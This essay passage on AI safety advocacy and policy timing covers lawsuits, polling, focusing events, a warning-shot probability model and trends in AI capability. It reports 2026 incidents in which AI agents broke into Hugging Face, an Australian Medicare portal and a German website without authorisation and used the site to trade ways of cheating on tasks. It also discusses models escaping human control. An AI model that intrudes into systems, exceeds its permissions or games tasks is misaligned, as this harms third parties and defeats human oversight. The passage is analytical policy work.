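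AI safety advocates could make the same complaint, that companies are gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to it. But these people are everyone on Earth, and no council speaks for them or has a recognised right to be consulted. The complaint works better against data centres, which have a location. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, and all but one went against the data centres. In a poll reported in *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026), 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community. These voters, like the Saami, were defending a particular place. However, many opponents of data centres object to electricity bills and water use, and a safety rule for frontier models would address neither. A company that loses in one county can also try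 to build in another.

### The victims AI already has

Some families blame chatbots for a relative's death. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified to a US Senate subcommittee that September. The parents have helped the campaign against unsafe chatbots in the same ways that victims helped earlier movements. They brought saved conversations as evidence, had the legal right to sue, and persisted.

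State governments followed. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for young users. Florida's attorney general thought the case popular enough to feature in his campaign advertisements (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026).

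These campaigns have already changed products and laws. In October 2025 California passed a law that requires companion chatbots to follow a procedure when a user mentions suicide, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. The next month Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. These measures address the harms the children suffered, but a developer could follow all of them and still train a model that escapes human control, just as governments could stop nuclear fallout and keep their nuclear weapons.

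Anger about chatbots might nevertheless help the campaign against catastrophic risk. The defendants include a leading developer of frontier models, and a parent who has learned to distrust its assurances about children may also distrust its assurances about superintelligence. But the anger might instead draw attention away from catastrophic risk, and legislators might pass a child safety law and feel that they have dealt with AI. California offers some evidence against this worry. Within about two weeks in 2025, its governor signed both the chatbot law and one requiring frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, although this doesn't show that either law helped the other to pass.

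Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The headlines warned of catastrophe, described present harms such as bias and misinformation, or described the benefits of AI. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but not less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence against the common charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It is weaker evidence about the bereaved parents, because their story would have to work in the other direction, from a present harm to a future one. Readers' reactions to a few headlines are also weak evidence of how legislators use their limited time.

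Social Change Lab designed experiments closer to what campaigners need. Its proposal on the funding site Manifund describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who act. The researchers planned to show different people different harms, including job losses, surveillance, AI warfare and extinction, and measure whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, one early result is that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. That may help advocates choose a subject for a leaflet, but it doesn't show that people who see the threat will join a campaign. To settle the matter, researchers could tell some participants about a chatbot death and measure, weeks later, whether they were more willing to act for limits on frontier models.

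The two causes already cooperate in street protests. About 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind in early 2026, and heard speakers on extinction as well as on children, jobs and corporate power. Earlier PauseAI protests there had drawn a few dozen. The crowd was larger because people with other grievances joined, and Transformer found many of them more concerned about art or the environment than about human survival.

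### Why most people worry and few vote on it

Most Americans already worry about an AI catastrophe that has no victims yet. Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. They worried even more about people using AI to harm others. A week later, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But most Americans want to slow AI down rather than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and liberals are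 now more likely than conservatives to fear that AI will end humanity.

Yet AI has little weight in how people vote. In October 2026 a New York Times/Siena poll asked voters to name, in their own words, the issue that mattered most to their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, while 22% named the economy. Hashim and colleagues report these figures and add that 3% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll chose AI as the country's most important problem.

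These results are compatible because the questions are different. People can be concerned about many issues at once, but they can name only one as the most important. If 100 voters are all very concerned about AI but all rank it third, behind the cost of living and health care, then all of them will tell a pollster that AI concerns them, and none will name it as their most important issue.

AI may rank low among voters' priorities partly because an AI catastrophe has no victims yet. A voter pays a higher grocery bill this week and can blame someone for it, whereas the catastrophe is a possibility with no date. To vote on AI, people must also believe that the candidates differ on it and that the winner could do something about it. Many people who fear extinction may doubt both. A more frightening message would do little to change their votes, because they lack a reason to think that voting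 on AI would help.

AI still affected some campaigns. One candidate's advertisement in Montana showed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. Hashim and colleagues think AI mattered mostly because it fed worries about jobs, electricity bills and corruption, all of which have victims today. They also quote Brad Carson, who leads a network of political funds that supports AI safety, on the value of "stitching together intense voters". Gun control and abortion have never been among the top five issues for most American voters, but the minority who vote on them can swing an election.

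In a House race with 300,000 voters, 0.5% is 1,500 people. If they all switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 3,000 votes, and in 2024 a California seat was decided by 187. But the poll's figure is an upper limit and covers data centres as well as AI. Some of those voters would have backed the same candidate anyway, and someone who votes against a data centre because of their electricity bill may have no interest in a pause. The number who would change their vote over catastrophic risk is probably much smaller than 1,500, and a campaign would first have to identify them.

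## Can advocates wait for a disaster to change minds?

A serious AI accident might give voters the reason to act that they now lack. Many people who work on AI risk expect governments to do little before a warning shot, an incident serious enough to reveal the danger but small enough to survive. Disasters have changed laws before, but less reliably than these people assume. And unlike an oil spill or a reactor accident, an AI disaster that convinced people of the danger could also leave no one able to respond.

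### How a disaster becomes a law

In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments suddenly take up ideas they have ignored for years. He described three streams that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as something they should fix. In the policy stream, experts develop proposals, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that the strongest ones are technically workable and easy to carry out. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and the public mood. When the three meet, a window opens and a proposal can become law. Attention then moves elsewhere and the window closes, often before anyone could write a proposal from scratch.

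Kingdon used the term focusing event for a sudden, visible harm that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. Another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, defined it more precisely in *After Disaster* as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and affects a particular place or group. The public and policymakers also learn of it at about the same time, so nobody can prepare to play it down before others hear of it. Groups that already wanted a change can then use the event as an argument, recruit people it has alarmed, and give legislators a proposal.

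The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. In August 1990, Congress passed a law on cleaning up oil spills after being stuck on it for fourteen years. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results. Birkland attributes the difference to how visible the damage was and to people having already taken sides on nuclear power.

### The same accident in different countries

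In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. People nearby received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray gives. Regulators tightened the rules on training and control rooms, and tens of thousands of people marched in Washington that May, but Congress did not end nuclear power. American utilities then ordered no new reactors for decades, but they had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s, before the accident and the march, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Sweden reacted more strongly than the United States did. After a referendum in 1980, its parliament resolved to close every Swedish reactor by 2010, but six are still running.

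Fallout from the explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, reached much of Europe in the spring of 1986. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. But France, which got most of its electricity from nuclear power, started building a new plant at Civaux in 1988.

The reactions to Fukushima differed just as much. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three Japanese reactors. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of Germany's reactors only the previous autumn. Within days of the meltdowns, Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline, and by July parliament had voted to close all the country's reactors by 2022. Britain's government named eight sites for new nuclear stations that summer. China stopped approving new reactors, resumed in 2012, and has built dozens since.

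The Fukushima accident had not made a tsunami in Germany any more likely, but Germany had an anti-nuclear movement that had been marching since the 1970s and a Green party that had already served in the national government. Merkel also had a ready proposal, because she could largely restore the phase-out law that the Greens and their partners had passed in 2002. Sixteen days after the earthquake, her party faced a state election it was in danger of losing. Harrison adds that the 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes had been worth about €73 billion in extra profits to the energy companies, so a focusing event can defeat an industry with a great deal to lose, though in Germany it did so after opponents had spent decades preparing.

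Harrison draws the same lesson from Europe's campaign against genetically modified crops. Activists had been organising since the 1980s, which helped them exploit the events of 1997 and 1998 that set off mass opposition. None of those events was a disaster, and Harrison points out that many movements grew after an injustice, as the Montgomery bus boycott did after the arrest of Rosa Parks. AI safety advocates who wait only for an accident may therefore miss other kinds of events that could mobilise the public.

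### A measurement that did the work of a disaster

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the mid-1970s. Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Nobody lived under the hole, and no patient could trace a skin cancer to it. Yet in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out.

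The measurement had this effect partly because chemists had predicted in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone. The public could see the loss on satellite maps and understand the possible harm to their skin. Governments had also signed a framework treaty on the ozone layer two months before the discovery was published, so diplomats already had a place to negotiate. However, Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates set the ozone hole aside in their talks because scientists had not yet explained it. The hole probably did more to alarm the public and to speed up the stricter rules that followed, when the industry already had substitutes in sight.

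AI safety advocates would like test results to persuade people as the ozone readings did. A test might show that a model can deceive its developers or copy itself to another computer. But ozone readings have an agreed unit, and any country with the right instrument could repeat them, whereas researchers usually need a company's permission to test an unreleased model in depth. Chemists could also calculate how much extra ultraviolet light would result from lost ozone, while AI researchers have no accepted theory for converting a test score into a probability of catastrophe. People may therefore dispute what a frightening result measured.

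### When the decisive event comes first

Waiting for a disaster to change minds works only if a survivable incident comes first and the world then has enough time to respond. Every government in Europe survived Chernobyl and could draw its own conclusions, but an AI that permanently escaped human control would leave no such opportunity.

A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose that survivable but serious incidents occur at random at an average rate of *a* per year, decisive ones occur independently at a rate of *b* per year, and an effective response takes *T* years. The chance that the first event is a survivable one is a/(a + b). The world must then get through *T* years without a decisive event, which has a probability of e^(−bT). The chance of a warning followed by enough time is the product:

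a/(a + b) × e^(−bT)

With the invented values a = 0.5, b = 0.1 and T = 3, a serious warning occurs every two years on average, a decisive event occurs every ten, and governments need three years to respond. The chance that a warning comes first is 0.83, the chance that no decisive event occurs during the response period is 0.74, and the chance of both is about 0.62. In roughly a sixth of cases, the decisive event arrives without warning. In just over a fifth, it arrives after the warning, while governments are still responding.

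| Change to the invented values | Chance of a warning and enough time |
|---|---|
| No change | 62% |
| Warnings come twice as often | 67% |
| The response takes one year instead of three | 75% |
| Only one warning in five starts a response | 37% |
| Decisive events become three times as frequent once the warning has come | 34% |
| Decisive events are ten times rarer throughout | 95% |

Under these assumptions, advocates gain more from shortening the response than from extra warnings. If the response takes three years, the chance cannot rise above 74%, however frequent the warnings are. Preparation shortens the response and may also raise the share of warnings that lead to one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligence, argue on their book's website that "we are not prepared to take full advantage" of major warnings, though it is unclear whether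 any will come (If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*).

The last row of the table explains much of the disagreement about waiting. People can reasonably wait for better evidence before accepting burdensome limits if they think a decisive event is very unlikely in any given year, but not if they believe the risk is already one in ten per year or soon will be. Historical comparisons do little to show which estimate is right.

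The model leaves out several possibilities. Both *a* and *b* may rise as AI systems become more capable. A response might start to lower the risk long before it is complete, or it might take effect on time and still fail. Humans might lose control gradually, with no single event that anyone could date. Governments might also act without waiting for a warning, since politicians who came to believe in the danger would be protecting their own lives. The formula shows which quantities matter, but it can't give the real odds.

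The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about *b*. At a rate of 0.1 per year, there would be a 74% chance of three years passing without a decisive event. The record is even more misleading for risks that can leave no survivors, a problem Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 50% chance of being hit by a large asteroid, about 500 would be hit. If 90% of those impacts left no survivors, 550 planets would still be inhabited, and only 50 of them would have an impact in their records. Historians on the surviving planets would put the risk at about 9%, when it was really 50%.

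The effect is strongest for the deadliest events, because those leave the fewest people to record them. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the historical record isn't biased in this way, so the effect is disputed. Either way, the argument that AI must be safe because it has never caused a catastrophe is weak, because people could make the same argument the day before the first catastrophe, whatever the risk had been.

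### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI safety advocates had several survivable incidents to point to. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computer systems while OpenAI was training or testing them, though no human had told them to. The public did not learn of the three best-known cases in the order they happened.

| Target | When it happened | When the public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
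|---|---|---|
| A German website for programmers | From May | 4 September |
| A data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 19 June | Late September |
| Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | July | 21 July |

The agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test when they gained wide access to Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House was monitoring the matter by 23 July.

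In August politicians responded mostly with letters. The cybersecurity committee of the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing (Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI's AI agent security breach*, 2026). In two letters, 51 House Democrats questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also broken into other companies' systems, and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 26 August OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face intrusion, which it called a "warning shot" for the company and the world (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

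The news got worse in early September, but Congress took almost no action. On 4 September researchers revealed that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the German site, using it to trade ways of cheating on tasks. OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported the same day that the requests for hearings had vanished "into the August recess void" and that no committee seemed to be planning one. The Senate was away until 14 September. House leaders had just cut two weeks from the calendar so that members could campaign in the midterm elections, and Congress was busy with a budget bill and a war with Iran. A bill to ban superintelligence had been announced, but Irwin expected it to make no progress.

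In Kingdon's terms, the incidents had produced a problem and several groups had proposals, but the politics did not favor reform. The agents' timing was bad for reformers, and no campaigner could have controlled it.

The silence ended sooner than Irwin expected. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Altman to open an inquiry, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also used recent warnings about the existential risk of AI to support the inquiry (Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). AI company employees had published their own warning in July, so it is hard to say how much the incidents alone moved Congress.

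Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. Witnesses came with specific proposals (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked for independent evaluations throughout a model's development and told senators, "These are our warning shots." The law professor Paul Ohm suggested strict liability, under which a company would pay for certain harms even if nobody could prove it had been careless. Hawley seemed to agree, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." The day before the hearing, the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, had urged Congress to investigate with the aim of regulation (Toh, 2026, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*). The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had also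 sued OpenAI, seeking a court order to keep its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

Australia's government moved faster once it knew about the Medicare breach. OpenAI had identified the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the responsible agency until 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI sent the notice to a public inbox, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about two weeks later and said that no personal information was believed to have been taken (SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). By 10 November, his government was planning a dedicated AI safety regulator (ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026)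 and "significant penalties" for companies that broke the rules (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

OpenAI began publishing a list of cases in which its models had misbehaved. It released at least six reports in mid-September (ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, 2026), and by 16 October the list had grown to 19. Most of these incidents dated from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one that the company rated critical, a model took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model spent someone else's cryptocurrency.

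### Warning shots or background noise?

Some of the people who studied the Hugging Face intrusion most closely thought it should have been a turning point. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the alarm "another Covid hoax". Irwin quotes both. An oil-covered beach looks bad to almost anyone, but agents breaking into a company's servers will frighten only people who already believe that more capable agents could do something far worse.

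Small incidents may even make people less worried, because each one that ends without visible injury can lead people to expect that the next will too. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* had already catalogued 44 cases, 21 of them from documents that Anthropic published about its own models. Responding to one set of OpenAI disclosures, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote, "We have become numb to all this." Even in October, after all three intrusions had become public, hardly any voters put AI first among their priorities.

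The Medicare breach in Australia drew the strongest government response of the three incidents, even though it was the last to become public and did no known harm to any patient. This suggests that familiarity with earlier incidents doesn't always weaken the response to a new one. One reason may be that the breach struck a particular community, as in Birkland's definition. Medicare covers nearly every Australian, and a foreign company's software had broken into it. The government also already had plans, and Information Age reports that the breach gave it "more fuel" for an AI safety law that it intends to introduce in 2027. The government has promised a regulator, but a working one is still some way off, and Australia has limited power over how an American company trains its models.

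A successful warning can also lead to the wrong remedy. At the Senate hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity company Dragos asked for better sharing of information about attacks and noted that many small utilities lack the staff to watch their networks. OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring. These are sensible reactions to a break-in. But if they prevented small incidents and left decisive ones just as likely, the world would get fewer warnings without being any safer. Halving *a* in the invented example cuts the chance of a warning with enough time from 62% to 53%. The safeguards might well make a decisive event less likely too, at least while models are too weak to get around them, and in that case they could be worth the lost warnings.

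Incident-reporting laws address a different weakness. The public and policymakers learn of Birkland's focusing events at the same time, but in 2026 the company usually knew first, and sometimes nobody knew for months. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered these events. Australia's planned law may make reporting compulsory, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Australians heard of the Medicare breach about fourteen weeks after it happened. OpenAI had not identified the breach for nearly eight of those weeks, so a duty to report would have shortened the delay by at most about six weeks unless the law also required companies to look for breaches.

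## Is there enough time for a movement of the usual length?

Past movements needed years or decades to turn a warning into binding rules, and a law on reporting incidents might save only a few weeks of that. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, models will be far more capable by the end of such a long campaign than they were at the start. How much this matters depends on why the older movements took so long and on how soon the worst dangers could arrive, which experts dispute.

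### How long earlier campaigns took

In 1950 two studies, one American and one British, reported that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. The US Surgeon General concluded in January 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs the next year and later banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. The states settled with the tobacco companies in 1998. In 2003 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a tobacco control treaty, which the United States has never ratified.

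Public alarm about the climate is often dated to June 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that human-caused warming had begun. Governments signed a framework treaty in 1992 and agreed in Kyoto in 1997 on binding emission limits for rich countries. The Kyoto Protocol took effect only in 2005, without the United States. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covered nearly every country, but it requires governments to submit targets, not to meet them. The United States has since left it twice.

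Opponents of nuclear testing moved faster. Nine years passed between the fallout that struck the *Lucky Dragon* in March 1954 and the partial test ban treaty of August 1963. By 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling had collected the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists against testing, and late that year the three nuclear powers suspended their tests. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed. A treaty banning all nuclear tests came only in 1996, and it is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so.

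| Campaign | First strong evidence or alarm | First binding rule | Later landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1950 | 1965, American pack warnings (15 years) | 1998 settlement (48 years), 2003 treaty (53 years) |
| Climate | 1988 | 1997, Kyoto Protocol (9 years) | 2015 Paris Agreement (27 years) |
| Nuclear testing | 1954 | 1963, partial test ban (9 years) | 1996 full ban, not in force (42 years) |

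The starting dates are debatable. If the climate clock starts with the first World Climate Conference in 1979, Paris took 36 years.

AI safety advocates have already beaten this timetable for a first binding rule. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and California passed SB 53, its law on frontier developers, in 2025. But the first rule is often weak, and in past movements a rule strong enough to change the outcome usually took decades. The cigarette pack warnings of 1965 did little to stop people smoking, and transparency laws may do just as little to prevent an AI catastrophe.

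### What used up the years

Researchers needed time to build the evidence against smoking, although many of them were convinced well before 1964. AI advocates can skip part of this work, because it doesn't take a 14-year study to establish that an agent broke into a company's servers. But an intrusion shows only that a hazard exists, and proof of the harm itself might come too late to act on.

Building organisations also took time. The first grassroots groups for non-smokers' rights appeared in the early 1970s, two decades after the studies. Opponents of nuclear testing were quicker, partly because the pacifists and Quakers who founded their main American group in 1957 already knew how to organise. AI advocates can also save time by working with unions and climate groups that already have members and staff, though these groups have their own priorities.

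Political openings are harder to speed up. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and the test ban followed ten months later. Negotiators also had a compromise ready. After years of arguing over how to inspect underground tests, which are hard to detect from abroad, they agreed to leave those tests out. Elections, at least, come on known dates. The Democrats won the midterms in November 2026, and Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the new Congress to give serious attention to proposals that the last one ignored, including bans on superintelligence. They also quote a party insider who said, "There is no plan."

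Opposition probably delayed the tobacco and climate campaigns more than anything else. Both had good evidence and established organisations long before their biggest results, but they faced industries with a great deal to lose. Five months before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. AI advocates can't avoid such opposition either, since the AI industry has money and is already spending it on elections.

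Climate campaigners also had to wait for clean power to become affordable, a delay that AI advocates may avoid. According to *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay written soon after the 2023 pause letter, solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did when it was written. Governments could not order a switch to clean power that nobody could afford. A company, by contrast, can stop a training run without waiting for new technology. It is much harder to check that a foreign rival has stopped too, a problem similar to the one over inspections that held up the nuclear test ban.

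The same essay advises AI advocates to "play a long game" by building organisations and relationships with officials before they know exactly which policies they want. This is good advice if the serious risks are years away, as the essay assumes. But the essay also concedes that AI will probably move faster than climate change, possibly much faster, and that either safety work will then have to speed up or regulation will have to slow AI down.

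### How far AI moves during a campaign

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines task length as the time a human expert would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model may finish them much sooner.

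*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that AI's time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recent growth has been faster. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months and reports that METR's update of 20 November 2026 found some abilities still growing exponentially.

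Suppose campaigners win a law three years after they start. If the length of task the best model can do doubles every four months, it would double nine times in those three years, a 512-fold increase. If the best model could do one-hour tasks when the campaign began, the best model when the law passed could do 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work.

| Length of campaign | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
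|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | 3 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | 35 times |
| 9 years, as for the partial test ban | 134 million times | 44,000 times |

The last row extends both trends for nine years and is not a forecast, because nobody has grounds to expect either to last that long. Even at the slower rate, a three-year campaign would end with a law drafted for much weaker models than those that exist by then.

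The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long humans take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at four months per doubling, an error that large would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about five months.

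A model with 512 times the time horizon is not 512 times as capable or as dangerous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for them than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also tested work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The update adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

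### Is progress itself speeding up?

AI progress may be accelerating, so campaigners may not be able to plan around a steady doubling time. In the autumn of 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up AI research. The team estimated that, on tasks with well-specified goals, the company's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that AI's help now probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If the faster pace holds, a three-year campaign will face as much AI progress as a six-year campaign would have at the earlier pace.

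The estimate is rough. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Outsiders must therefore trust METR's judgement on the point that matters most to them.

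*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling the rate of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so output grows with the square root of each. If computing power stays fixed, making the methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

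Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. If better models make research faster, and faster research produces better models, the gains could compound, and a naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. But each step adds uncertainty, and an initial speed-up of 1.4 times would give much smaller numbers.

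In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. On 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both could be true if researchers now need AI's help just to keep up the old pace. The October finding still deserves more weight, because it is a measured trend and Kavukcuoglu's claim was a remark in an interview.

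Past forecasts give reason not to count on slow progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Progress was also faster than Cotra expected. In January 2026, Cotra's middle forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and by early March one model had already raised the record from about five hours to about twelve. These were mostly forecasts of what AI would be able to do, so they are weaker evidence about when it might cause a catastrophe.

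### If the effects take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think test scores are a poor guide to the timetable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the slow adoption of those products by people and organisations. Factories took decades to gain much from electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades too. If they are right, campaigners have time to gather evidence, recruit members and wait for openings, as the climate movement did.

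Some data from inside the companies support them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark trend with the tasks that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google. For 1 September, the trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. This was 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Critics have suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible, which would make the models look weaker than they are.

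Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual change in offices and hospitals, but a weaker reason to expect a gradual loss of control. A company can use a model for AI research in its own data centres without waiting for anyone else to adopt it, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that greater intelligence would easily turn into power over the world, and expect ordinary safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access to keep working. If they are wrong, their evidence about factories is not very reassuring. A campaigner who worries mainly about jobs can therefore plan for a campaign lasting decades, while one who worries about automated AI research in 2027 has to look for much faster precedents.

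### Europe's fast campaign against GM crops

The European campaign against GM crops is the most promising of these precedents. Scientists first spliced genes into a bacterium in 1973. During the 1980s, groups such as the German Greens and Britain's Green Alliance questioned the technology's safety, but most of the public had barely heard of it. In 1990 the European Community adopted a directive that required companies to get approval before they released or sold GM organisms, which later gave opponents a decision they could block.

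The triggers came close together. In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. This gave Europeans a reason to distrust officials about food, though the disease had nothing to do with GM crops. American GM soya began arriving in Europe the same year, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. In August 1998 the researcher Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, a claim that other scientists disputed.

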